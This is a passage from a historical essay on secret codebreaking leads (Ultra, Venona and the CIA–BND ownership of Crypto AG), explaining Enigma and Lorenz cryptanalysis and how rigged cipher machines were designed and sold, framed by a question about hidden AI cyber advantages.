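# Secret codebreaking advantages from Ultra to Crypto AG, and what they suggest about hidden AI cyber leads

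## What a secret codebreaking advantage is, and the three main cases

A government has a secret codebreaking advantage when it can read another government's protected messages while the other still believes they are safe. Western governments held several in the twentieth century, and three of them left enough records for close study. Ultra was the British, later Allied, reading of German ciphers in the Second World War. Venona was the American effort to read Soviet intelligence telegrams from the 1940s. In the third case, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. All three are forms of signals intelligence, or intelligence from intercepted communications, whether or not anyone had to decipher them.

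### Ciphers, keys and codebreakers

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message, the plain text, into an unreadable one. A very old cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. If the number is three, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. Moving letters along the alphabet is the method, and the number three is the key, a changeable setting that sender and receiver agree on beforehand. Firms sell cipher machines, soldiers lose them and clerks defect, so a sensible designer assumes that the enemy knows the method and relies on keeping the key secret. Enigma, the German machine behind much of Ultra, was originally a commercial product for businesses. *ULTRA* (Raymond Miller, 1991) recounts that Polish codebreakers obtained a commercial model, which gave them a general idea of the machine's construction but no solutions.

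Interception means getting hold of a message on its way. With radio, an operator within range needs only a receiver to hear the Morse for DWWDFN and write it down, without any idea what it means. Messages can be intercepted years before anyone understands them. The US Army began collecting enciphered Soviet telegrams in 1939, according to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a volume of documents that the CIA and the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, issued together. Thousands of telegrams piled up before anyone in the Army could read them.

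Cryptanalysis is the work of reading an encrypted message without being given the key, such as recovering ATTACK from DWWDFN. This example is easy because every letter is shifted the same number of places in the alphabet, so an analyst can try all 25 possible shifts until an English word appears. Enigma's three rotors, with 26 positions each, had 17,576 possible starting positions, and a plugboard multiplied the number of settings so much that trying them all by hand was hopeless.

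A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the sender and receiver keep secret and use only once. Soviet code clerks used such pads in the 1940s. A clerk first looked up each word or phrase in a codebook, which listed a four-digit number for it, and then added digits from a page of the pad. Suppose the codebook number is 4829 and the next digits on the pad are 7315. Adding each pair of digits without carrying gives 1134, which the clerk puts in the telegram. The receiver has the same page and subtracts 7315 to recover 4829. An eavesdropper who has only 1134 can't work out the original number, because any four-digit number could have become 1134 with the right pad digits, and all pad digits are equally likely. This protection fails if two telegrams use the same page, because subtracting one from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between their codebook numbers,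 which an analyst can work on.

### Why the target's ignorance matters

A secret lead is an ability to read or enter a target's systems that the target does not know about and would act against if it did. The risk of that response explains most of what the holders of such leads did. If the target had no good response, the holder would gain little from keeping the lead secret.

The obvious response to learning that a cipher has been broken is to change it. Miller points out that Ultra was useful only while the Germans were unaware of it, since they could switch to another system that might be harder to break. The Soviet Union did change all its systems in 1948, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, and whatever the reason, the Western agencies lost traffic they had been reading. Weaker evidence comes from a December 1945 newspaper report, *PEARL HARBOUR MUDDLE*, published after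 a congressional inquiry had disclosed that the United States could read Japanese messages. In it, unnamed officials complained that nations all over the world were already recasting their codes. They regretted the disclosure and had a reason to exaggerate the damage, but the reaction they described is what one would expect.

A target can also send messages by courier instead of transmitting them. This is slow, but the arrangements often exist already. Soviet intelligence stations in wartime America, for example, cabled their important messages and sent bulky reports home in diplomatic bags. Third, the target can keep using the compromised cipher to send false messages. This should worry codebreakers most, because they have learned to trust the source and are then worse off than with no lead at all.

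Colleagues can endanger a secret codebreaking lead as easily as enemies can. According to the Navy Department Library, American intelligence personnel stole a Japanese code that American cryptanalysts were already reading. If the Japanese had discovered the theft, they would have changed their codes, and the cryptanalysts would have lost the ability to read their messages.

A target may know that others are attacking its messages without knowing that the attack can succeed. Moscow was in this position during the Second World War. In June 1941 Finnish troops found scorched codebooks in the Soviet consulate at Petsamo. Within months an agent in Berlin warned Moscow that the Finns had passed a Russian codebook to the Germans, who were working on it. Moscow did not replace the book until late 1943. Benson and Warner explain that the warning caused no great alarm because one-time pads protected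 the messages, and a codebook alone would not be enough to read them. Moscow was right in principle, but some of its pads contained duplicate pages, which weakened that protection.

### Ultra, Venona and Crypto AG

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from deciphered German messages, much of it from Enigma traffic. Polish mathematicians first solved the Enigma machine around the turn of 1933 and gave the British what they had in July 1939, a few weeks before Germany invaded Poland. From then until Germany surrendered in 1945, the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, later with American partners, read the German armed forces' traffic on a growing scale. After the surrender, the congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor published letters by George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, which mentioned that the Americans, with British help, had decoded German messages. Time reported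 that Marshall begged the committee to cut the references, that it refused, and that the Germans first learned of the break this way. The secret is still usually said to have ended in the spring of 1974, when, according to *Ultra revelations*, the British government relaxed its ban on any reference to Ultra and Frederick Winterbotham, who had controlled its distribution, published *The Ultra Secret*. A CIA review called the book "a prolific source of misinformation" because Winterbotham worked from memory. By November 1977, according to Andrew in *The secrets Whitehall will not reveal*, researchers could see a first batch of the decrypts in the public archive.

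The US Army's codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia started Venona on 1 February 1943 as a small project on Soviet diplomatic telegrams. The colonel who ordered it seems to have feared that Moscow and Berlin might make a separate peace. Years later, the decrypted telegrams revealed mostly espionage. The senders included Soviet military intelligence and the agency later called the KGB. A fault in the production of their one-time pads let American and allied analysts read portions of more than 2,900 telegrams sent from 1940 to 1948. The project closed in 1980, and the US government released the translations from July 1995 onwards, long after Moscow had found out about it. According to Benson and Warner's volume, nobody in the West knows how or when Moscow found out, but the belief in the West is that two Soviet agents, William Weisband and Kim Philby, gave the flaw away, and that the Soviets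 had seen its consequences by the late 1940s. If so, Western governments kept Venona officially secret for more than forty years after its target had learned of it.

Crypto AG was the firm of Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer whose machines many governments bought. In the 1950s he informally agreed with his friend William Friedman, a leading American cryptologist, to sell secure models only to approved countries and readable machines to the rest. Readable machines are cipher machines whose traffic the agency that weakened them can decipher with enough computing power. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, dates the agreement to 1953, while Crypto Museum traces the first proposal to 1950 and stresses that nobody put the deal in writing. The CIA and the BND became joint owners on 12 June 1970. The CIA held the firm alone from 30 June 1994 and sold the business in 2018. In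 February 2020, Greg Miller exposed the operation in the *Washington Post*, alongside German and Swiss broadcasters. His article, *The intelligence coup of the century*, drew on internal CIA and BND histories. The targets were the firm's customers, which Miller puts at more than 120 countries and *Operation Rubicon* at over sixty. Some customers got secure machines, so neither figure is the number of victims.

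The Crypto AG dates come largely from a CIA history that the public has seen only in excerpts. The best check on them is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's delegation for intelligence oversight. The delegation obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic, but found the passages on Switzerland often imprecise and in places demonstrably wrong. *Fall Crypto AG* also puts the German withdrawal at the end of 1993, some months before Crypto Museum's date. The two dates would be consistent if the Germans decided to withdraw in one year and transferred their shares in the next. The ownership is about as well established as a covert operation can be, but small details deserve more caution.

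### Three kinds of lead

The three cases differ in where the weakness came from, which determines how long a lead can last and what the target can do about it.

With Ultra, the Allies solved a cipher that the Germans had chosen. This kind of lead gives its holder very little control. The Allies had to find the key again every time the Germans changed it, and the Germans could have shut them out by adopting a better machine for any reason. But a solved cipher provides current messages about the enemy's immediate plans.

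Venona exploited a mistake in messages that the target had already sent. For a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pad pages, and Soviet missions used most of them between 1942 and 1944. The Americans had a fixed set of telegrams enciphered with those pages, which Moscow could not recall. Some passages remained unreadable after 37 years of effort. Venona stretches the idea of a secret lead a little, because the old telegrams stayed just as readable after Moscow learned of the flaw. Secrecy still helped investigators act on the contents, since a warned Soviet service could pull out the agents whom the telegrams described.

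At Crypto AG, the agencies themselves built the weakness into machines that their targets then bought. This kind of lead is the easiest of the three to renew, because the owner also designs the next model. But it works only against customers. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, Miller notes, because they suspected the firm had ties to the West, so the operation could not read the ciphers of the two governments that Washington most wanted to understand. The lead also has a single point of failure, because proof that a spy service owns the manufacturer warns every customer at once. By contrast, a German admiral who distrusted his Enigma settings would not necessarily have alarmed the army.

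Real operations mix these cases. The Poles who solved Enigma had help from documents that a German official sold to French intelligence. When Japan's foreign ministry moved to a new cipher machine in the late 1930s, it sent identical messages in the new system and in the old one, which the Americans could already read. This gave the Americans the material they needed to solve the new machine. Users made mistakes throughout this history, and codebreakers have rarely solved a well-designed cipher without them.

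### Software flaws and the question about AI

In computing, a software flaw is an error in a program that lets someone make it do what its makers did not intend. For example, a program might set aside memory for a name of twenty letters but never check the length. A longer name would spill into neighbouring memory, where the program may keep its own instructions. An exploit is a working means of taking advantage of the flaw, in this case an overlong "name" whose extra letters the computer runs as commands. A patch is a new version of the program that repairs the flaw, here by checking the length first. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to those who could repair it, who have therefore had zero days to do so.

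An unpatched zero-day in a target's systems fits the definition of a secret lead. Patching the flaw ends the lead, just as changing a cipher ends a codebreaker's. Unlike codebreaking, which only lets its holder read messages, an exploit can let its holder enter a system and alter or destroy things there.

Suppose a state or company secretly had AI that was far better than anyone else's at finding and exploiting software flaws. Are Ultra, Venona and Crypto AG good evidence about whether it could gain, use, share and keep such a lead?

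To answer that, it helps to follow a lead from start to finish. Someone first has to gain it, by solving a cipher or rigging a machine. Every use may then give it away. Allies want a share, which brings in more people who can talk. The holder has to keep the lead while the target replaces its equipment, and may lose it to a spy, a careless politician or one of the thousands of people who worked on it. We can compare codebreaking with AI only after considering all of these stages.

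## Breaking Enigma and Lorenz with machines

The Allies had to break two German cipher machines to gain the lead that became Ultra. The German army, air force and navy used Enigma for messages in Morse. Lorenz, a bigger machine, enciphered teleprinter traffic between major headquarters, on links such as Berlin to Salonika. The codebreakers attacked both with machines of their own, which are now the most famous part of the story. The records only partly support the conclusion that these machines produced the lead and that any state with enough engineers could have had it.

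### Enigma's keys

When an Enigma operator pressed a letter key, an electric current lit a lamp showing the cipher letter. The current first crossed the plugboard, a panel on which cables swapped letters in pairs. It then passed through three rotors, discs whose internal wiring turned each letter into another. A reflector, which joined the 26 letters in 13 pairs, sent the current back through the rotors by a different route and out through the plugboard to the lamp. The right-hand rotor moved one place at every keystroke and moved the middle rotor once every 26 keystrokes, so the cipher letter produced by any given key kept changing.

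Enigma's reflector made the machine convenient because the same setting both enciphered and deciphered messages. But it always sent the current back by a different route, so no letter could be enciphered as itself.

The operator's daily key had three main parts. He took three rotors from a set of five and put them in a given order, which allows 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 arrangements. The rotors had 17,576 starting positions. Ten cables then joined twenty of the letters on the plugboard. *Counting the Possible Plugboard Settings* gives the number of ways to do this as

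26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) = 150,738,274,937,250.

Here 26! counts every possible order of the alphabet. The divisors remove differences that don't matter: the order of the six unplugged letters, the order of the ten cables, and which end of each cable goes where. Multiplying the three parts gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ keys. A machine that tried a million keys a second would need about five million years to try them all. Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, also counts 676 positions of the rings that determined when one rotor advanced the next, and gets about 10²³. Codebreakers could usually leave the rings until later, because the middle rotor often stays still over a short stretch of text.

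German experts relied on numbers like these. Miller quotes one who judged that Enigma, with its keys properly handled, was "virtually incapable of solution". But a large number of keys doesn't by itself make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces each letter with another, using one scrambled alphabet throughout, has 26! or about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, more than Enigma, yet newspapers print such ciphers as puzzles. Solvers guess that the most common cipher letter stands for E and check that guess before they know the rest, so they don't have to try the alphabets one by one. Enigma removed these frequency patterns, so its attackers needed some other way to test one part of the key without knowing the others.

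### The Polish bomba

*Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history published by the National Security Agency, describes how the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski combined equations with documents the French had bought to work out the wiring of Enigma's rotors. He also had to know how the plugboard connected to the first rotor, and he guessed correctly that the wires ran in alphabetical order. The British were astonished to learn this because they had never tried that order.

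Knowing the wiring did not reveal the settings, which changed with every message. The Poles found the settings by exploiting a German procedure. The operator chose three letters as the rotors' starting position for his message and enciphered them twice to guard against garbling. In Wilcox's example, the operator typed LERLER and sent KOSRLB, so an eavesdropper knew that the first and fourth cipher letters stood for the same letter. In about one message in eight, a repeated letter came out as the same cipher letter both times, and only some rotor positions could produce that. The bomba, a machine of three linked pairs of Enigma copies, took two hours or less to run through the positions and find the ones that fitted. Writing in 1977, before most of the records were open, Deutsch says in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* that the Poles for a time read three-quarters of all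 Enigma messages.

Late in 1938 the Germans added two rotors to the original three. Choosing three rotors from five raised the number of possible rotor orders from six to sixty, so the Poles needed ten times the machinery. Rejewski worked out the wiring of the new rotors, as he had with the old ones, but the Polish service could not build that many machines. In July 1939 it gave its work, including its mathematical methods, to the British and French.

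### How a crib rules out rotor settings

Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician who joined Bletchley Park in September 1939, saw that the Germans could stop repeating the starting position at any time. He instead designed a machine that worked from a crib, a stretch of plain text that the codebreaker guesses a message contains.

Take a made-up intercept that begins QETKWQB, and suppose the codebreaker expects the word WETTER, German for weather. If the word started at the first letter, its E would stand against a cipher E, which Enigma could not produce. One place further along, nothing clashes:

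| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crib | W | E | T | T | E | R |
| Cipher | E | T | K | W | Q | B |

A six-letter crib passes this check by chance about 79 per cent of the time, but a 25-letter crib only about 37 per cent, so long cribs are much easier to place.

The letters in this alignment form a loop. W becomes E at position 1, E becomes T at position 2, and T becomes W at position 4. To test a rotor setting, the codebreaker guesses which letter the plugboard joins to W, say A. Suppose that at this setting the rotors and reflector turn A into K at position 1. The plugboard must then turn K into the cipher letter E, so a cable joins E and K. At position 2 the plugboard therefore turns E into K, and if the rotors turn K into M, a cable must join M and T. At position 4 the plugboard turns T into M, and if the rotors turn M into P, a cable must join P and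 W. But the guess joined W to A, and a letter can have only one cable, so the guess is wrong.

There are only 26 possible guesses for W, counting the case where it has no cable. If every guess leads to a contradiction, no plugboard could have produced this message at this rotor setting. The codebreaker can therefore rule out 150 trillion plugboards without testing each one, and has to search only the 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 rotor settings.

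One loop isn't enough to rule out a wrong rotor setting. Each of the 26 guesses has about one chance in 26 of closing the loop by accident, so on average one passes. With three separate loops through W, a guess passes one time in 17,576, and a rotor order produces about 26 false alarms across all its positions. With four loops it produces about one, but few cribs contain that many loops.

Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, found a way to rule out more rotor settings with each crib. If a plugboard cable turns E into K, it also turns K into E. In the example, T becomes K at position 3, which is outside the loop. The plugboard turns T into M, so the rotors must turn M into E, which the plugboard then turns into K. Any other result is another contradiction. Welchman's diagonal board, a grid of wires, built this symmetry into the machine. According to Wilcox, it cut the surviving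 rotor settings from thousands to a few.

The Turing–Welchman machine, called the bombe, did all this electrically. Each statement such as "a cable joins W and A" had its own wire, and rotating drums that copied the Enigma rotors connected that wire to the wires for everything that followed from the statement. Current applied to the wire for one guess reached the wires for all its consequences at once. At a wrong rotor setting, the current usually reached all 26 wires for W, which meant that every partner for W was impossible. If it did not reach all 26, the machine stopped, an operator wrote down the setting, and a colleague tried it on a checking machine.

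### Bombes in numbers

The first bombe began work at Bletchley Park in March 1940. The second, which arrived that August, was the first with a diagonal board. *Historical background*, an edited version of the bombe section's secret end-of-war report, has the best series of figures: 16 machines in operation at the end of 1941, 49 a year later, 99 at the end of 1943 and 192 at the end of 1944. The total was 211, which agrees with Wilcox's figure of about 210. When Germany surrendered, 1,676 members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, and 263 men were running and maintaining them.

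By early 1943 a standard bombe took 16 minutes to run through the 17,576 rotor positions, about 18 a second. Its three banks of drums could test three rotor orders at once, so a single machine needed 20 runs to cover all 60. The runs took over five hours, plus ten minutes to change the drums between runs and 35 to 50 minutes to set up the connections. Twenty machines could cover all 60 orders in one run each. In March 1943 the British introduced a faster model that completed a three-rotor run in a minute and a half, so changing the drums and setting up the connections each took longer than the run itself.

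The report also claims an efficiency of 97.6 per cent, but this figure leaves out about 42 per cent of the jobs. The bombes did 36,002 jobs, of which 20,414 "came up", meaning that they produced the key, and 505 were missed. The efficiency figure compares only those two groups. The other 15,083 jobs most likely produced nothing because the crib was wrong. The bombes rarely missed a key when the crib was right, but people still had to supply a correct crib.

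The United States Navy built its own bombes after the German U-boats switched to a four-rotor Enigma, which multiplied the positions by 26. Its designers, Wenger, Engstrom and Meader (1944), described the project in a secret memorandum to their director, *Bombe Project History, April 1944*. The German navy chose its three ordinary rotors from eight, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 orders, and the first American plan was to build 336 bombes, one for each order. After cryptanalysts found ways to rule out many orders in advance, the US Navy settled on 96 bombes, though it eventually had 121. Each completed a four-rotor run in 20 minutes, testing about 380 positions a second. By the spring of 1944 the naval keys no longer filled the machines' time, and the Americans spent about 45 per cent of it on other German keys at British request.

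### Lorenz and Colossus

Breaking Lorenz required a different kind of search. A teleprinter sends each letter as five on-off signals, which the codebreakers wrote as crosses and dots. The Lorenz machine added its own cross or dot to each of the five signals. Two matching signs gave a dot, and two different signs gave a cross. Adding the same signs again restored the original, so the receiver needed only an identical machine at the same setting.

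Lorenz used twelve wheels to produce the signs it added to a message. Five of them, the chi wheels, had 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions and moved one position with every letter. The five psi wheels moved together but irregularly, because two motor wheels sometimes held them still. Each wheel had its own pattern of crosses and dots, which the Germans changed from time to time. A codebreaker who knew the patterns still had to find where each wheel had started for a given message.

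The way in was a slight unevenness in German text. Michie and Good (2001), in *General Report on Tunny*, explain it in an internal history that they and a colleague wrote in 1945, Tunny being the British name for the machine. Take only the first two of the five streams. At each place, write a dot if the signal stays the same from one letter to the next and a cross if it changes, then add the two results together. In a sample of German messages this gave a dot 63 per cent of the time, mostly because operators typed long rows of repeated punctuation. The psi wheels' contribution, treated in the same way, gave a dot about 70 per cent of the time, partly because nothing changes in either stream while the wheels stand still. Two dots or two crosses add up to a dot, so the combination is a dot with probability

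0.63 × 0.70 + 0.37 × 0.30 ≈ 0.55.

If the codebreaker removes the first two chi wheels from the cipher text at their correct starting positions, about 55 per cent of the places should therefore be dots, compared with about half at wrong positions. In a message of 10,000 characters, that means roughly 5,500 dots rather than 5,000, and chance typically shifts the count by only about 50. The two wheels have 41 × 31 = 1,271 combined positions, and even the highest count among the wrong ones will seldom reach 5,200.

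Analysts first did the counting by hand, on a message of about 4,000 letters. This worked but was far too slow for regular use. In December 1942 the mathematician Max Newman got the job of mechanising it. His first machine, Heath Robinson, compared two loops of paper tape, which stretched and slipped out of line. Its successor, Colossus, represented the wheels electrically and needed tape only for the message, which it read with photoelectric cells at 5,000 characters a second.

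A 10,000-character tape therefore took two seconds to go round, so testing 1,271 positions one at a time would take about 42 minutes. Later Colossi had five counters, and *The Special Fish Report*, a wartime description of the machine, explains that operators used them to test five successive positions at once. This reduced the work to 255 passes, or eight and a half minutes.

The speed was useful only because the analysts had divided the problem. The five chi wheels together have about 22 million combined positions. Testing five positions in each two-second pass, a Colossus would have needed more than three months for one message. Starting with two wheels cut this to minutes, and the other three were then much easier to find. Colossus often did no more than remove the effect of the chi wheels, and another section then removed that of the psi wheels by hand, guessing German words as it went.

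### How many messages, and how late

At first the codebreakers were often too late. Deutsch cites an Enigma setting from 26 October 1939 that they solved only on 17 January 1940, 83 days later. By the time France left the war, the British and the Poles in France had deciphered between 8,000 and 15,000 messages, about 1,000 of them during the Norwegian campaign and 5,000 during the German attack in the west. Deutsch finds little sign that these messages affected the fighting.

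Volume then rose with the number of bombes. The bombes did 14,965 jobs up to the end of 1943 and 15,302 in 1944 alone. Carter, in *The Turing Bombe*, puts the peak at about 4,000 messages a day. With one solved key, codebreakers could read all of that day's traffic on a network, so they could read far more messages than there were successful jobs.

Delays shrank most clearly for U-boat messages. In early 1943 the British usually read them 36 hours late, and occasionally ten days late, by which time a submarine could have traveled a long way. Once the American bombes were in full operation, in the spring of 1944, the Allies found the day's key after an average delay of twelve hours. For the rest of the day they could read everything immediately, and a translation was ready about twenty minutes after a U-boat had transmitted.

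After its first three months, Newman's section was setting two or three Lorenz messages a week. By the end of March 1945, with ten Colossi either in use or on the way, it had found the chi settings of 358 messages in one week.

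## Selling the target a weakened machine: how Crypto AG was bought and run

Ultra took hundreds of bombes because the Allies had to attack whatever cipher machines the Germans chose. After the war, American codebreakers saw a chance to influence which machines other countries chose. A draft history by the National Security Agency (NSA) notes that the break-up of the colonial empires created dozens of new states that needed cipher machines. In 1951, William Friedman told American officials that Boris Hagelin's company was the only one in the world selling cipher machines on the open market, according to *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015).

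### The Hagelin agreement

The Americans could already read messages enciphered on most Hagelin machines. The wartime M-209 enciphered each letter with six wheels of pins, which all moved one step at a time. Around 1950 Hagelin developed a mechanism that moved the wheels irregularly, and the existing methods of solving his machines stopped working. In 1954 an American study group warned that traffic from the new model, the CX-52, would "tax our present facilities severely".

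Friedman wanted to keep such machines away from governments whose messages the United States hoped to read. Crypto Museum reports that in January 1950 he proposed paying Hagelin $700,000, plus $600 a month as a consultant, to move to America, sell only machines whose messages the Americans could read, and let the CIA control sales of the CX line. The committee overseeing the NSA's predecessor didn't trust Hagelin and rejected the plan, then rejected a revised version in June 1951. Greg Miller nevertheless dates the first handshake agreement to a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1951. Hagelin acted as if he had a deal. He reported on his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine.

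He had several reasons to cooperate. He felt loyal to the United States and hoped for more orders from it. The Americans could also ruin him by releasing surplus M-209s, which dealers were already offering for as little as $2 in 1947.

In December 1953 Hagelin and the NSA's director, Ralph Canine, agreed that the NSA would list the countries that must not get CX machines or one-time-tape machines, which automate the one-time pad. Hagelin also promised the Americans first refusal if he ever sold the company. Two days later the board in charge of American signals intelligence rejected the deal, partly because a list of forbidden customers would reveal the NSA's targets. Any such arrangement with an outside supplier has this problem, because the supplier must know which governments to deny strong machines.

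Friedman tried again in February 1955, during a week at Hagelin's home in Zug. His top-secret *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)* (Friedman, 1955) begins with his interest in the firm's new equipment but later calls the offer "the real object" of the trip. The BBC's *How NSA and GCHQ spied on the Cold War world* compared several versions of the report, which the NSA had released with different passages blacked out, and established that British intelligence had also approved the offer and that Hagelin accepted on the spot. Hagelin wanted nothing in writing. He would refuse to supply secure machines to the listed countries, and he would not be paid for doing so. The NSA would write the CX-52's manuals and tell NATO that the machine was secure if properly used.

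The two men also agreed on secret labels for versions of the CX-52. The CX-52a had the full irregular movement and was the strongest, while the CX-52c worked like the old machines and was the weakest. The number plate omitted the last letter, so both versions carried the same model name. Belgium had more than 200 of the strongest version, while Brazil had 60 of the weakest and Argentina had 13.

The NSA then broke its side of the bargain when its staff refused to recommend the CX-52 to NATO or to hand over the list of forbidden countries. Hagelin also suspected that the German electronics company Siemens was selling one-time-tape equipment to Egypt, Yugoslavia and India (Dobson, 2020, *Germany as an intelligence 'Great Power'?*). Unsold machines piled up in his warehouse, and in early 1956 he secretly began selling them to forbidden countries. By late 1957 he had sold 347 in Asia and the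 Middle East. He also sold to Latin America, and the NSA could hardly object because it had never admitted having targets there.

### From a licence to rigged machines

In 1957 Hagelin turned 65 and wanted to retire. Friedman urged the NSA to buy the company, but officials there thought it was too risky and expected to break at least some CX-52 traffic anyway. In 1958 the NSA passed its files to the CIA, which planned to pay $2 million until its accountants valued the company at less.

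The CIA settled for a licence, which it signed on 10 November 1960. Hagelin kept the company and could sell anything to NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden, but his sales to all other countries had to follow a chart. The amount he was paid is uncertain, even though the published figures come from the same CIA history. Crypto Museum gives $600,000 for lost sales plus $75,000 a year, and Miller gives $855,000 plus $70,000 a year. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* gives nearly a million dollars a year, but that is probably the total for the first five years, which comes to $975,000 on Crypto Museum's figures.

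After the agreement was put in writing, Hagelin went beyond withholding his best machines. He persuaded Brazil, which had bought CX-52s with one-time tape, to exchange them for a version whose messages could be read. In 1963 the CIA and NSA agreed to rewrite the manuals so that different customers would get different advice on how to use a machine securely. The manuals could weaken the encryption because badly set pins made the machine repeat its pattern much sooner.

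The shift to electronics then let the NSA design the ciphers itself. By the mid-1960s, customers were about to abandon mechanical machines, and Hagelin's engineers knew almost nothing about circuits. The NSA designed the cipher for the firm's first electronic model, the H-460, and delivered the design in March 1965. Miller dates the machine's launch to 1967. Crypto Museum, in a more detailed account, dates its announcement to 1970 and reports that the Italian army returned the first 82 machines because of faults, and that the company relaunched the model in 1972 after Siemens partly redesigned it. On either account, the NSA designed a cipher for Crypto AG's customers before the CIA owned any of the company.

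### What made a machine readable

Machines like the H-460 generated their key with shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step it outputs the digit at the left end and moves the others one place to the left. It fills the gap on the right with the sum of the digits from certain cells, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The machine added this stream of digits to the message, much as Lorenz did with the stream from its wheels.

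Suppose a four-cell register starts at 0001. If each new digit is the sum of the first and second cells, the register produces 000100110101111 before it repeats. If each new digit is the sum of the first and third cells, it produces only 000101. Changing one connection shortens the sequence from fifteen digits to six. When the sequence repeats, two parts of the message use the same key, which exposes them just as duplicate pages exposed the Soviet telegrams.

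Real machines used larger and more complicated circuits, in which a weakness was much harder to spot. The NSA analyst Peter Jenks realised that a skilled mathematician could design a circuit whose output looked endlessly random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. He tried a related idea on the mechanical CX-52. His version looked stronger because it took longer to repeat, but he could predict how its wheels moved. Hagelin knew this and said nothing, and customers ordered large numbers of the machine, believing it was more secure.

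A designer could also shorten the effective key, which Dover and Aldrich say happened in some machines. Suppose a buyer believes that a machine has 2⁶⁰ possible keys, but a design flaw means that an attacker who knows about it has to try only 2³⁵. A computer testing a million keys a second would need about 36,500 years to try all 2⁶⁰ keys, but less than ten hours to try 2³⁵. The buyer, who doesn't know which keys can be skipped, would still think all 2⁶⁰ had to be tried.

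Crypto Museum knows of only one machine that sent its key along with the messages, though some press accounts claimed that the machines generally did this. It was the CSE-280, a voice encryptor that hid the key in the signal that synchronised the two ends of a call. The Syrian army used it and eventually found that it was weak. In the other machines the weakness was in the cipher itself, so a codebreaker needed to know the design and have a powerful computer. The NSA also still had to intercept the messages. But rigging could cut the time needed to break them from months to seconds, according to Miller.

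This approach made discovery less likely because a weak cipher, unlike a hidden key, can pass for an honest mistake. But any other government with the same knowledge as the machine's owners and enough computing power could read the traffic too.

### Buying the company in secret

The CIA's arrangement depended on Hagelin, who was ageing, and the agency did not trust his son, Bo. In January 1967 a French official offered to buy the firm for the French and German governments, and Hagelin told the CIA. The NSA did not want the French involved, and in March 1969 it told the Germans that it wasn't interested itself. It reconsidered that September, when the Germans seemed ready to go ahead without it. The CIA and the BND then agreed to buy the firm in equal shares, without France.

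*The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) gives the price as $5.75 million, while Crypto Museum gives 25 million Swiss francs and converts this to about $7 million. Most of the difference probably comes from the conversion. A dollar was worth about 4.3 francs in 1970, so 25 million francs was about $5.8 million. The partners had planned to spend $7 million.

They hid the purchase with a structure that Hagelin had set up around 1950 to reduce his taxes. Crypto AG belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein with bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so no register named the owner. A local law firm, Marxer and Goop, provided a nominal owner and refused to discuss its clients.

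In June 1970 Hagelin's foundation sold its rights to a German trust company. The trust company passed the ownership document to the German federal property administration, which passed it to the BND. The BND then transferred half the shares to the CIA. The lawyers thought the trust company was the owner, the trust company thought it was acting for the property administration, and neither knew about the CIA. Siemens had agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked further questions. Around 2000, when journalists were again asking about Crypto AG, its chief executive argued that the Liechtenstein holding made outside involvement impossible.

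The BND's cipher office sent its designs to the company through an advisory board that Siemens provided. The NSA sent its designs through Intercom Associates, a CIA cover company, and through the American firm Motorola, which built the electronics for some of the machines. The chief executive knew who the owners were, but almost nobody else at the factory did.

Ownership gave the agencies less control than one might expect. NSA staff who visited in August 1970 found engineers improving machines for almost any customer who asked. In 1978 the NSA discovered that a new engineer, Mengia Caflisch, had designed a data encryptor that it couldn't break. The factory finished fifty before it could fit a weaker chip, and the owners allowed their sale only because the buyers were banks. Around 1980 the owners recruited a Swedish mathematics professor, Kjell-Ove Widman, to work inside the firm and supply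 ciphers that the agencies could break. He found that the hardest part of his job was explaining to colleagues why he was replacing their designs.

### Who was allowed a strong machine

Crypto AG made at least two versions of each product. Crypto Museum says that NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could at first buy the secure one. Dover and Aldrich describe a narrower agreement that protected only the United States, West Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, along with their banks. The two accounts may describe different periods, because the NSA kept removing countries from the secure list. By the late 1980s it had removed Italy, Spain, Greece, Portugal, Turkey and Belgium.

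It made sense to give allies strong machines because Soviet codebreakers could also find any weakness that the NSA could exploit. In the 1950s, the NSA had worried that poor French ciphers were leaking NATO secrets to Moscow. But strong machines also kept the NSA from reading allies' messages. Crypto Museum concludes that the agency wanted to sell readable machines to everyone, while the BND opposed selling them to allies and wanted to keep both secure and readable versions. The list of countries allowed secure machines kept getting shorter, probably because each country on it meant a permanent loss of intelligence for the NSA, while Soviet codebreaking was only a possible danger.

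### Dealing with rivals

Rigged machines were useful only if customers couldn't buy better ones elsewhere. The NSA began with its allies, offering to let NATO countries manufacture American and British cipher designs free of charge so that they would have little reason to develop and export their own. British officials initially refused, in June 1962, because they were earning money from machines sold to Canada and Australia. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, feared that if Britain stayed out, it might become an American target and lose access to other countries' ciphers. GCHQ won the argument at a Treasury meeting on 10 July.

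In Germany the BND visited new cipher companies and offered help with designs and export licences if they made their machines readable. The owner of one company, TST Timmann, agreed at once, but the BND thought him unpredictable and also placed one of its own engineers in the firm.

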